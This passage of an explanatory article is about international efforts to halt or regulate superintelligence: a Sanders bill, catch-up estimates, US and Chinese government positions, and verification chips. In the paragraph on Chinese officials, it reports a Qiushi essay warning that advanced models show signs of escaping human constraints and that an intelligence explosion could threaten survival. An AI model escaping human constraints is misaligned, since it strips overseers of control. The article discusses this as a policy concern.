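Bernie Sanders's bill to outlaw superintelligence would bind only developers within reach of American law, though it would not need China's consent. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. An American ban could still be useful as an opening offer in negotiations, or if researchers produced important safety research before a Chinese company caught up.

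The Trump administration has resisted broad regulation. It wants federal legislation to replace the growing variety of state laws, and Trump has opposed a slowdown. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November's elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Yet the administration had ordered one company to restrict its best models three days after the company released them. It evidently objects less to intervening against a particular model than to rules that bind companies in advance.

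Chinese officials have recently sounded more worried. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for AI systems from development to use, according to the news site ifeng. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes talks look more promising, but it doesn't show that China would let American inspectors into its data centres.

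The two governments could start on the technical work without agreeing to halt anything. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with openness and confidence-building, as earlier arms-control agreements did. One obvious project is a chip that can prove what it is being used for, so that fewer inspectors need to enter sensitive sites. A 2024 estimate was that a version secure enough for rival states would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.
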